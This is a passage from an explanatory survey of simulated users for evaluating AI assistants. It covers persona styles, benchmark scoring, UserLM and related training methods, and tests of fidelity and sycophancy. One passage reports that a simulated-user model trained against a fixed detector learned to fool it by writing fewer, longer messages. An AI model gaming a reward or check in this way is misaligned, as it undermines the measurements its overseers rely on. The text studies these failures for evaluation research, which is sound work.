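Writing style is the easiest trait to isolate, because one can reword a question without changing its meaning. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people. The questions came from tests of reading, common sense and programming. A model checked that each new version still contained the information needed for the answer. The researchers also had the questions rewritten in Standard American English, to separate the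 effect of a style from the effect of rewriting.

The scores of the ten models depended on the style of the questions. Qwen-3 32B answered 78% of common-sense questions correctly with the personas that gave the highest accuracy and 73% with those that gave the lowest. On programming problems, the figures were 18% and 12%.

Some of this gap comes from sorting personas by their results, since the best group will always look better than the worst one. The effect is more likely to be real if different models score low with the same personas. They did for reading, with a correlation of 0.84 between models, and to some extent for programming (0.44). For common-sense questions the correlation was only 0.07, so much of that gap could be noise.

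The styles that lowered scores had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. Fourteen personas were among the lowest-scoring for at least six of the ten models on all three tests, and nine of those described someone who hadn't finished high school. Spelling and grammar don't explain this, because the instructions specified correct American English.

This result need not conflict with SimulatorArena, where adding a writing-style profile barely improved agreement with people's ratings. A style can change how well an assistant performs without helping a simulated user predict a person's rating. In a conversation, an assistant can also ask what the user meant, while the models in this experiment had to answer a single message.

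Truong and colleagues stress that their personas don't represent how any real group writes. When a model imitates the writing of someone without a high-school diploma, it may produce a stereotype. The experiment shows that assistants are sensitive to wording, but it can't measure how much worse they serve real people with less education.

Style changed the ranks of the ten models tested only slightly, because their abilities differed so much. It could matter more among closely matched models. When Truong and colleagues applied the changes they had measured to a public programming leaderboard, a model could fall 19 places or rise 14, depending on whose style the test used. This assumes that the other models' scores stay the same, which exaggerates the movement if all the models do worse with the same styles.

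### What an average hides

An average over users depends on how many of each kind are in the test. Suppose two tutors get these invented success rates:

| | Patient students | Impatient students | Average, half of each | Average, 80% patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Tutor B | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | 64% |

Tutor B has the higher average score if half the students are patient, but Tutor A does if 80% are. Neither average shows that Tutor A fails with most of the impatient students. A school with many impatient students should choose Tutor B, even if Tutor A ranks higher on the leaderboard.

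The personas in *PersonaChatBench* have this problem too. Deng and colleagues wrote them to cover different ways of asking for help, not to match how common each type of user is. The benchmark's average scores therefore can't predict how an assistant would do with a real population, though the scores for each persona can still show where to look for problems.

Scores from studies with people also depend on who takes part. In *Lost in Simulation*, the American success rate was 45.2% in a sample where nearly half the participants spoke AAVE. If one in five had spoken it, and each group's success rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 48%.

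### Is it the assistant, the user or the simulation?

A lower score with a difficult user reflects a weakness in the assistant if a better assistant could have done the job with that user. In the health conversations, even a patient who volunteers little must answer a direct question if they know the answer. GPT-6 Luna covered 34.3% of the required questions with the private, impatient patient, 11 percentage points less than with the informed patient. MiniMax M3 covered 60.6% with that private patient, so a better assistant could have covered many of the questions Luna missed.

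But the patient had also asked for a short, focused conversation. MiniMax scored only 63.1 for meeting that patient's needs, while Luna scored 94.4. Part of Luna's low coverage may therefore come from doing what the patient wanted. Assistants may not have to choose between coverage and meeting patients' needs, since Grok 4.6 covered 59.0% of the questions over all patients and scored 97.0 for meeting their needs.

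Sometimes the user's instructions conflict with the scoring rule. The travel tasks give credit only if the assistant records a choice. In one task, the user wanted to put off choosing, and GPT-6 Luna respected this. It got full marks for the user's needs and zero for the task, but that zero is not evidence of a fault in the assistant. In another, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional, and got full marks for the task and zero for the user's needs. Kimi K3 got full marks for both on the same task by asking for confirmation first, so the conflict there was avoidable.

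A scoring rule can also give an assistant a higher score when the user talks more. In finance, assistants can earn credit for a point made in any reply. The neutral client left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, while clients with personas left that early in 7%. These early exits partly explain the neutral client's lower scores, which don't show that the assistant gave that client worse advice.

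A developer can check whether the simulation is causing a difference in scores between personas. The first step is to repeat the same conversation several times to see how much the score varies by chance, and the second is to have another model play the same persona. If an assistant does badly with impatient students played by one model but not by another, the result probably depends on how the first model acts out impatience.

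Reading the transcripts helps, but a simulated user that talks like its persona may not act like it. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested models on 2,460 tasks and found that one can't be inferred from the other. For example, a simulated writer might complain about long emails in every message and then approve a two-page draft.

Automatic checks have similar limits. In *PersonaChatBench*, 95.7% of the audited conversations outside health passed a check of whether the simulated user had kept to its persona and the facts. GPT-6 Luna did most of the auditing and also played most of the users. The audit compared the simulated users with their persona cards, not with real people, so a simulated impatient student could pass even if no real impatient student would behave that way.

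## Can simulated users be made more realistic?

Researchers have made simulated users write and behave more like people, but a more human-like simulated user often doesn't give a better estimate of how an assistant will do with people. The main methods start from real conversations instead of invented personas such as "an impatient student". They differ in what they change, how many conversations they use and what they leave unsolved:

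| Method | What it changes | Conversations used | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of real people | The prompt | 21,637 | Writing is still too polished |
| Training on users' messages | The model | 343,951 | Task details go missing |
| Further training with rewards | The model | About 199,000 | Long tasks, and detectors still spot it |
| Learned descriptions of a person | How the profile is written | 3,200 to about 170,000 | Little carries over to new tasks |
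| Mixing two models | Who plays each conversation | None for training | The gains are small |

### Copying real people's habits

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases its profiles on 21,637 English conversations by 7,311 people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands, each with examples from that person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with the example "hmm i think the older people". SimulatorArena's profiles only describe such habits, while these examples also show the model playing the user how far to take them. This process produced 7,275 profiles, some of which include the person's age, education or job.

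The researchers then had GPT-4o repeat 600 of the conversations with and without a profile. A judge, also GPT-4o, decided whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects:

| | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Knowledge of the subject | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
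| Pace of the conversation | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Knowledge matched almost every time, which raises both averages. The average over the other four rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so the profiles helped a lot, but the simulated user still failed to match two times out of three.

Zhu and colleagues call the low starting point the "Formalism Ceiling". Without a profile, GPT-4o writes correct, wordy messages whoever it is playing. When it played a student who writes "u" for "you", it opened with "Hi there!" and a polished request about the functions of government. With the profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things the government does". Style remained the hardest thing to copy, even with a profile.

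A profile can also make the simulated user too expert. In conversations about technology, the match for knowledge fell from 99% to 89%. The profile describes a person's average behavior over several conversations, so an instruction to use technical terms accurately can be wrong for a conversation about something that person didn't understand well.

These results probably overstate how well a profile would work in a new conversation. The researchers removed any examples taken from the conversation being repeated but kept the commands. In 530 of the 600 tests, GPT-4o had read that same conversation when it wrote the commands.

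### When a simulated user overacts

Zhu and colleagues describe a second failure, "Directive Amplification", in which a model exaggerates an instruction about how to behave. Some τ-bench tasks contain such instructions, for example that the customer is "extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with these instructions and 514 without them. Two developers who simulate the customer with different models could therefore test their agents on very different customers, even if they use the same task and instructions.

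Removing these instructions also raised the agent's average success rate in the online shop from 61.4% to 68.4%, and the rate rose with all six models that played the customer. It hardly changed at the airline.

Zhu and colleagues then added randomly chosen profiles of real people to the tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 68.4% to 64.9% in the shop and from 48.3% to 45.1% at the airline. They present this as a realistic stress test, but the drop is uncertain. Across the 12 combinations of model and domain, the change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, and the average fall is less than twice its standard error.

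Some of the new failures also look like the simulated customer's fault. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations, but with a terse profile it told the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent canceled four. A careful agent would have asked which ones, but a real customer with four reservations would probably have named the two. In another task, the customer had to insist on a refund five times without canceling, but with a hesitant profile it agreed to cancel the first time. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it gives the person's style the "highest priority".

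### Training a model to be the user

A profile changes only the prompt, so the model is still an assistant playing a part. Naous and colleagues changed the model itself. An assistant learns by predicting the reply to a user's message. To make UserLM, they turned this around:

1. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and set aside other people's conversations for testing.
2. GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a general statement of what the user wanted, without the details.
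3. A base model, which had no assistant training, learned to predict the user's first message from this statement. It learned to predict each later message from the statement and the conversation so far.
4. After the assistant's last reply, the model had to predict a special marker that ends the conversation.

A conversation with three user messages therefore gives four training examples, one for each message and one for the ending. This teaches the model when people tend to leave, but not why, since WildChat doesn't record whether they were satisfied, fed up or called away.

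Naous and colleagues first measured how well the model predicted what real users wrote. They used perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the token the person wrote next. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant made from the same base model.

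UserLM-8B also stuck to its role and its goal more reliably than GPT-4o, and was much better at ending conversations. Three other tests allow a comparison with people:

| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pangram's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

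The Pangram result makes UserLM-8B look more human than it is, because detectors like Pangram mostly learn to recognize assistants' writing. The detector that Gul and colleagues trained on UserLM-8B's own messages gave the model an average of only 12.7 out of 100.

### Is a harder user more realistic?

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with 65 short math and Python problems, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o would do with real users.

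The experiment can't establish this, because no people worked on the same problems. The midpoint between the two scores is 66%. If GPT-4o would score below that with people, UserLM-8B gave the better estimate, and if it would score above, the ordinary simulated user did.

Part of the fall may come from UserLM-8B's mistakes. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't meet a requirement it hasn't been told about. UserLM-8B also added many more demands of its own, such as avoiding Python's built-in "min" and "max" functions or naming a function "rabbit". An assistant that used the name UserLM-8B asked for might fail the automatic check if the check expected a different one. Real users forget things and add demands too, but the study doesn't show how often they would on these problems.

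UserLM-8B did poorly in later comparisons with people in customer service. Zhou and colleagues gave it 62.0 on their User-Sim Index and found a calibration error of 14.0 percentage points. GPT-4o did better on both measures. They attribute the agent's low success rate with UserLM-8B to trouble following instructions, as they do for the other specially trained models.

Kantharuban and Mueller found a much larger error with UserLM. The agent's success rate was 39 percentage points away from the 61% it achieved with people, so it must have succeeded only about 22% of the time. The share of failures caused by the user was 54 points away from the figure with people. It isn't clear why the two studies differ so much, but they ran the simulated customers with different software and prompts, which may matter a lot for such a small model.

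Both studies gave UserLM-8B detailed τ-bench instructions, although it had been trained with general statements of a goal. The results are therefore good evidence against using it as a τ-bench customer, but weaker evidence against training models on users' messages. Such models have done better on writing tasks. In tests by Mehri and colleagues, UserLM-8B came closest to real users, though the test conversations came from the same source as its training data. A writing assistant also improved after practicing with a fine-tuned simulated user.

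### Do stronger assistants make worse simulated users?

Naous and colleagues conclude that "better assistants yield worse simulators". For example, GPT-4o mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time in one test, while the stronger GPT-4o did so 39% of the time.

But their evidence comes mainly from two pairs of models: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and Llama assistants with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the published scores, the larger model in each pair did better on three of the six tests and worse on the other three, though some differences are tiny. (The paper's text reports fewer wins for the larger models.) These results don't support a general rule that stronger assistants are worse.

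Later studies also found no consistent advantage for larger or more capable models. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable GPT models were better simulated users, but saw no reliable pattern in other families. Mehri and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like real users than their smaller versions did. Yet Llama 3.1 8B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, and the smaller Qwen models showed no consistent trend.

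A likely explanation is that playing a user takes two abilities that don't always improve together. The model has to follow a complicated brief, which stronger models usually do better. It also has to drop its assistant habits, which more assistant training may strengthen. Which effect is larger depends on the model and on what the researchers measure, so a developer can't choose a simulated user by its general ability.

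Model size may help more when the model has been trained to play the user. UserLM-8B beat the 1-billion-parameter version on all six tests, but this compares only one pair of models.

### Mixing two models

Since models differ in which kinds of user they fail to reproduce, two together might cover more of the real population than either does alone. Mehri and colleagues tested this by choosing at random which of two models would play the user in each conversation. They compared the mixed conversations with real ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is closer:

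| Pair | Coding: better model alone | Coding: mixed | Writing: better model alone | Writing: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

Some improvement over the average of the two models is to be expected for mathematical reasons. If $P$ is the distribution for real users and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are those for the two models, then:

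$$\text{JS}\left(P, \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{\text{JS}(P,Q_1)+\text{JS}(P,Q_2)}{2}$$

Beating the better of the two models is the more demanding test. The mixture did so for some pairs whose behavior differed, but not for Gemma and Claude Haiku, which behaved alike.

Even the successful mixtures differed from real users much more than two sets of real users differed from each other. Mixing also doesn't improve any individual conversation. If one model's messages are always too wordy and the other's always sound too confident, an equal mixture will have the first fault in half its conversations and the second in the other half.

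### Staying on task while sounding natural

Models trained on users' messages usually sound more natural than prompted assistants but convey less of the task. In tests by Gul and colleagues, UserLM-8B, which was trained on users' messages, conveyed 64% of the information in its tasks, and 50% of its conversations fooled at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6-Luna, a prompted assistant, conveyed 86% of the information, but only 5% of its conversations fooled a detector.

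Focusing only on making simulated users convey the whole task can make them sound less like real users, and the reverse is also true. The surest way to convey everything is to paste the whole task into the first message, which few people do. A short, vague message is the easiest way to sound like a casual user, but it leaves out details of the task.

Gul and colleagues therefore rewarded both when they trained UserLM-2.0. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on real users' messages, much as Naous and colleagues had done. The model then practiced by talking to an assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, and received a reward for each conversation:

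$$R = Q\,(C + N + T)$$

- $Q$ is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself or acts as the assistant, and 1 otherwise.
- $C$ is the share of the task's information that the model conveys.
- $N$ is 1 if a detector considers the messages more likely human than not, and 0 otherwise.
- $T$ is 0.2 if the model ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

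If the model conveys four of five pieces of information, fools the detector and stops too early, its reward is 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. If it conveys all five and stops at the right time but doesn't fool the detector, its reward is 1.2. If it copies its instructions, its reward is 0.

The detector has to change during training. When Gul and colleagues kept it fixed, the model learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing fewer, longer messages. So they retrained the detector every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations and some older ones.

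The next table shows the results, including two versions with a different reward. A valid conversation meets the conditions for both task and naturalness:

| Simulated user | Information conveyed | Sounds natural | Ends the conversation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 before the rewards | 76.0% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| – with a fixed detector | 88.7% | 11.3% | 73.4% | 7.8% |
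| – with no reward for sounding natural | 90.4% | 42.0% | 56.2% | 20.7% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% |

A badly chosen reward for naturalness was worse than none. Far fewer conversations sounded natural with the fixed detector than with no naturalness reward. Using a language model as the judge also made conversations sound less natural, with pass rates of 14.0% and 24.5% for two versions.

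UserLM-2.0 improved mainly at staying on task. The share of conversations that sounded natural rose by less than four points, and the model became easier to spot with two of the three detectors after the rewards. Its average score on the detector trained to recognize it fell from 25.3 to 9.4 out of 100. Its score rose only on Pangram, from 50.7 to 59.2. The rewards kept gains in completeness from making the model less natural, but they didn't make it much more like a person.

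UserLM-2.0 behaved much like real users in some ways. It repeated 39.0% of the pieces of information it gave, and people repeated 38.8%. But it used a median of 59 words for each piece, while people used 34.

Long tasks remain difficult for simulated users. When the task contained one piece of information, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, but only 13% were valid when it contained seven. For real users, the figures were 88% and 82%. The tenant's letter to her landlord, which has nine pieces of information, would probably be even harder.

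A developer can partly work around this by running more conversations and discarding the invalid ones. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205 with GPT-5.6-Sol. But discarding so many conversations on long tasks would leave a test with mostly simple requests, unless the developer kept generating conversations until every task had enough valid ones.

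The model was also trained only on ordinary chatbot conversations and with a single assistant. It was not trained to open files and check an assistant's work, which users of document assistants often need to do.

### Learning how to describe a person

All the profiles discussed so far came from a general model that received a prompt to write them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write better ones. The simulated user stays the same, and only its description improves:

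1. The small model reads a conversation and describes the user's task and general behavior.
2. A simulated user with this description talks to an assistant.
3. A judge compares the result with the original conversation and explains what the description missed.
4. The small model rewrites the description using this feedback, then learns to produce the better version straight from the conversation.

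An early description might call someone "goal-oriented", which gives the simulated user little to act on. After training, descriptions are more specific, for example that the person adds requirements one at a time instead of listing them at the start.

GPT-5.4 mini then used the descriptions to repeat 700 conversations and rated how closely the user's behavior matched the original, from 1 to 10. The average was 3.41 with descriptions from the untrained model, 3.90 with those from GPT-5.5 and 4.95 with those from UserRepGen-4B. The small model beat the much stronger GPT-5.5, but a score of about 5 out of 10 leaves plenty of room for improvement. Two of the seven collections in the test contain simulated conversations, so 200 of the 700 originals didn't come from real people.

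Mehri and colleagues also ran the test that SimulatorArena lacked: they took a description from one of a person's conversations and used it to simulate another. They did this for 147 people, with four versions of the simulated user that all had the same task:

- no description of behavior
- a description of somebody else
- a description from another conversation by the same person
- a description from the conversation being simulated

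Even a description of a different user made the simulation more realistic, probably because it showed the model how users behave in general. A description of the same user, drawn from another of their conversations, improved realism modestly further. A description drawn from the conversation being simulated worked much better, but much of its added benefit may not carry over to the user's next conversation.

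The descriptions do contain information that helps tell people apart. GPT-5.4 mini was asked to pick out another conversation by the same person from four candidates. It was right for 75 of the 147 people when it used UserRepGen-4B's descriptions and for 65 when it used the full conversations, while guessing would be right for about 37. Mehri and colleagues point out that this is also a privacy risk, because someone could use such descriptions to link a person's anonymous conversations.

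### Turning a person into numbers

Kantharuban and Mueller's method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), represents each user's behavior as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It draws on about 170,000 conversations. A language model compares what a person wrote with what four simulated users would have written at the same point, and with other people's conversations. It then writes commands that capture the differences. One network learns to turn a conversation into an embedding, and another turns the embedding into commands. Any language model can then use these commands and examples from similar users to play the person.

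A third network can generate new embeddings, so developers can simulate people who aren't in the data. On PRISM, 81% of these simulated users wrote in a style very close to some real person's, compared with 67% for the next-best method. But only 69% of the real people had a simulated user that close to them, compared with 78% for UserLM.

For writing assistants, CUE reduced RealUserSim's large error in the ratings of finished documents. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the simulated user, the error fell from 5.80 points to 2.21, which is still more than the difference between two people doing the same task. Kantharuban and Mueller don't report this error for a simulated user without a profile, so it isn't clear whether either method is better than using no profile.

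They do make that comparison for customer service. This table shows how far the agent's success rate was from its 61% with people, in percentage points. The profiles and embeddings didn't come from the people in the study:

| Model playing the customer | No profile | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

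Each method comes closest to the human results with one of the three models. RealUserSim's good result with GPT 5.4 Mini may also be partly luck, because the share of failures caused by the user was 38 points from the human figure with a profile and 8 points from it without one. A developer who adds realistic profiles therefore needs to compare the results with those of real people again, using the same model that will play the user in the actual test.

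## When does a simulated result hold for real people?

A comparison between assistants holds for real people if using simulated users raises or lowers every assistant's score by about the same amount, or if one assistant is so much better that differences in these errors can't change the ranking. A success rate or an average rating by itself needs a correction based on data from real people.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

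A comparison between assistants depends less on level fidelity (doing something as often as people do) than on effect fidelity (changing as much as people do when the assistant changes), because an error that is the same for both assistants cancels out. If $R$ is an assistant's score with real users, $M$ is its score with simulated users and $e = M - R$ is the error, then:

$$M_A - M_B = (R_A - R_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

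Here is an invented example with two assistants:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60% | 65% | B |
| Simulated user that adds 10 points to both | 70% | 75% | B |
| Simulated user that adds 15 points to A and 5 to B | 75% | 70% | A |

Both simulated users overstate success by 10 points on average, so they would look equally good if only the average were checked. But only one ranks the two assistants in the same order as real users do. The other reverses the order, which could happen if Assistant A made many mistakes that a patient simulated customer helped it fix, while B made few. If B had scored 75% with real users, it would still have come out ahead in simulation, by 80% to 75%, despite the same uneven errors.

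Studies of search engines show the same dependence on how far apart the systems are. *AutoSim* (2026) compares a simulated searcher's ranking of 14 search systems with a ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.65, so about 82% of the pairs matched. Among the six systems closest in quality, 10 of the 15 pairs matched on one year's data and 14 of 15 on another's.

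A simulated result is also more likely to hold when the systems being compared are of the same kind. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that the better of two simulated users generally matched the ranking based on real users' satisfaction when the systems shared an architecture, but was less reliable when the systems were more varied. This is probably because the simulated user makes similar errors with similar systems. A developer comparing two versions of one tutor can therefore rely on simulated results more than a school comparing tutors from different companies can.

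### Do simulated users push back when people do?

The most direct test of effect fidelity in ordinary chatbot conversations found that one simulated user didn't react to disagreement as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Simulated users wrote the next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for example by disputing the reply or insisting on the user's position.

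| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

Opus 5.5 pushed back more than twice as often as people, but it reacted to being challenged. Luna's rate was closer to that of people, but it didn't react to being challenged on this measure. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, so their differences are rough estimates.

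Luna's responses depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time when a model judged the assistant's position correct and 48.8% of the time when the model judged it incorrect. The rates for real people were 19.3% and 23.8%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

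This matters for tests of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter users or give in to them. Such a test should show whether a tutor keeps a correct answer when a student objects to it, as the real student in the harmonic mean lesson objected to the correct pair 20 and 20. If the simulated student objects mostly when the tutor is wrong, a tutor that always gives in will often be right to do so.

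A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the assistant was wrong in about 39% of the cases where Luna disputed a challenge, compared with about 25% for people. Huang therefore goes a little too far in concluding that a user like Luna applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong. A developer can deal with much of the difference between Luna and people by scoring objections to correct and incorrect answers separately, or by instructing the simulated user to dispute a correct answer.

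The size of Luna's failure is also uncertain. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said the assistant had misread the request, often with the words "I meant". Counting half of these as pushback shrinks the gap between Luna and people from 12 points to about 5, and counting all of them removes it. The assistants' challenges and endorsements also came from different conversations, so differences in topic may explain part of people's reaction.

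Huang tried two remedies. The first was to show Luna real users' replies from similar situations. This lowered its overall rate of pushback to about 24%, closer to people's, but Luna still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements, so level fidelity improved and effect fidelity did not. The second was to tell Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This produced a realistic difference between challenges and endorsements, but mainly by stopping Luna from correcting its own position. Luna still disputed about half of the challenges that were wrong, and it may have just been following the instruction to react to disagreement.

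### A deliberately unhelpful assistant

Real people in Huang's data weren't randomly assigned to an assistant that disagreed with them. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 897 paid participants to shop for clothes with one of two assistants. One was helpful, and the other subtly misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a worse search engine. Across 4,146 conversations, the average satisfaction score was 0.38 with the helpful assistant and 0.23 with the unhelpful one. The frustration scores were 0.06 and 0.16, respectively.

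The researchers then tested three simulated shoppers based on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which said it could leave if it became too annoyed. The second was also given three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. The examples and training data came only from people who had used the helpful assistant, so the unhelpful assistant was new to all three.

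In Google's announcement of the study, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the prompted shopper largely failed to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two simulated shoppers became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A trained detector still identified nearly all the simulated conversations. It gave them an average human-likeness score of 0.004 out of 1, so a simulated user can react in the right direction without passing as human.

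It isn't clear why real examples helped here but not in Huang's experiment. An assistant that can't find the right shoes may give a much stronger signal than one that politely disagrees. The two shopping assistants were also designed to be very different, whereas a developer usually has to choose between two reasonable ones. A language model inferred the frustration in the simulated conversations from the text. With real shoppers, its judgments correctly showed which assistant was more frustrating but exaggerated the gap.

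### The right ranking from mostly wrong individuals

Simulated users can rank assistants correctly even if they rarely predict what a particular person prefers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models and rank them without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and one had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two on many people's preferences and adapted one of these to each participant. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's background, values and stated wishes for AI.

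The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as people did, and the models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.98. For individual rankings, Kendall's τ was only 0.11, so about 56% of pairs were in the same order. Between people's rankings and their own ratings of the same conversations, τ was 0.57. As with the tutors in SimulatorArena, averaging removed much of the noise. The average here covered more than 1,800 sets of conversations.

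This result depended on showing the models in random order. GPT-4o ranked the model shown first as the best in 44.9% of cases and the model shown last as the best in only 7.2%, while people slightly preferred the last. Because the order was random, the bias affected all four models equally and canceled out. If one model had always come first, the simulated ranking would probably have favored it.

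The ranking was less reliable for the two closest models. When GPT-4o ranked people's own conversations instead of holding new ones, it matched individuals better (0.22) but swapped the top two models, which people had rated within 1.5 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

Kirk and colleagues also found that when a person became more flattering or agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, whereas it became less sycophantic when a simulated participant did the same. A simulation study of whether flattery builds up over a conversation could therefore get the direction of this effect wrong, even if it ranked the four models correctly.

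### Why realistic statistics are not enough

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic simulations also predict treatment effects better. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three language models received each participant's profile and predicted their beliefs, support for policies and actions, all on a 100-point scale.

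The models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost the same as those of simple regressions fitted to real data (23 to 24 points). But the models misjudged the effects of the messages by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicting individuals and the error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

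A simulation that predicts individuals more accurately can be worse at predicting the effect of a message. Li and Ji chose a prompt by how well it predicted people who had seen no message, which is all a researcher can check before running the experiment. The chosen prompt included examples of similar people. It had the lowest error in predicting individuals with all three models, but it raised the error in the estimated effects of the messages in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

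This can happen because most of the variation in people's answers is unrelated to the message. A simulation can capture that variation well and still get a small difference between two groups wrong. The study used surveys and small, older models, so its figures don't carry over to tutoring, but the same reasoning applies to any comparison.

*SimEval-IR* (2026) compares simulated searchers on two sets of search data and finds that those with more realistic clicking tended to rank search systems more accurately, with a correlation of about 0.43 in absolute value. Realism is therefore a reasonable basis for discarding poor simulated users, but the correlation is too weak to show that a realistic one will rank assistants correctly.

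Even a measure designed for effects can hide a failure. To score outcome sensitivity, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues calculate how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error than otherwise. If $\Delta$ is this increase, the score is:

$$100\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}|}{2}\right)$$

If errors raised people's negative reactions by 12 percentage points and didn't change the simulated user's at all, the simulated user would still score 94 out of 100. Reporting the two changes side by side is more useful than reporting only the score.

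### Should developers rely on simulation at all?

Simulated users are useful because they let a developer test more cases than any study with people could. A developer can test 20 versions of a tutor on hundreds of problems, with patient and impatient students, and repeat all the tests after each change. Many of the faults found this way are real even if the simulated student is unrealistic. If a tutor gives away the solution as soon as a simulated student writes "just tell me", the tutor needs fixing, whether one real student in five writes that or one in fifty.

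Tests with simulated students don't show how common a fault will be with real students, or whether the tutor would fail when students behave in ways the simulated ones never do. Running more simulated conversations doesn't solve this. With 10,000 of them, the margin of error on a 75% success rate is less than one percentage point, but the rate with real people could still be 12 points lower. In discussing τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues say that good results with a simulated user show that an agent can handle that simulated user.

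The case against simulation is that its errors are hardest to predict when they matter most. A developer may have checked a simulated student against people using last year's tutors, but the simulation may be wrong in different ways with a new tutor that teaches differently. The developer can find out only by having people use the new tutor, and once those results are available, the simulation may seem unnecessary.

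People don't have to repeat the whole test, though, because simulation can narrow 20 versions to three for them to compare. This risks discarding the version people would have liked best, so it makes sense to include one or two rejected versions in the human test. If people prefer a rejected version, the simulated ranking isn't safe to use for that choice.

### A practical procedure

Zhou and colleagues recommend broad testing with simulated users, followed by a smaller test with people. Together with the other studies, their advice suggests these steps:

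1. Decide whether the test has to find faults, rank assistants or estimate a success rate. Ranking needs effect fidelity, and an uncorrected success rate needs level fidelity.
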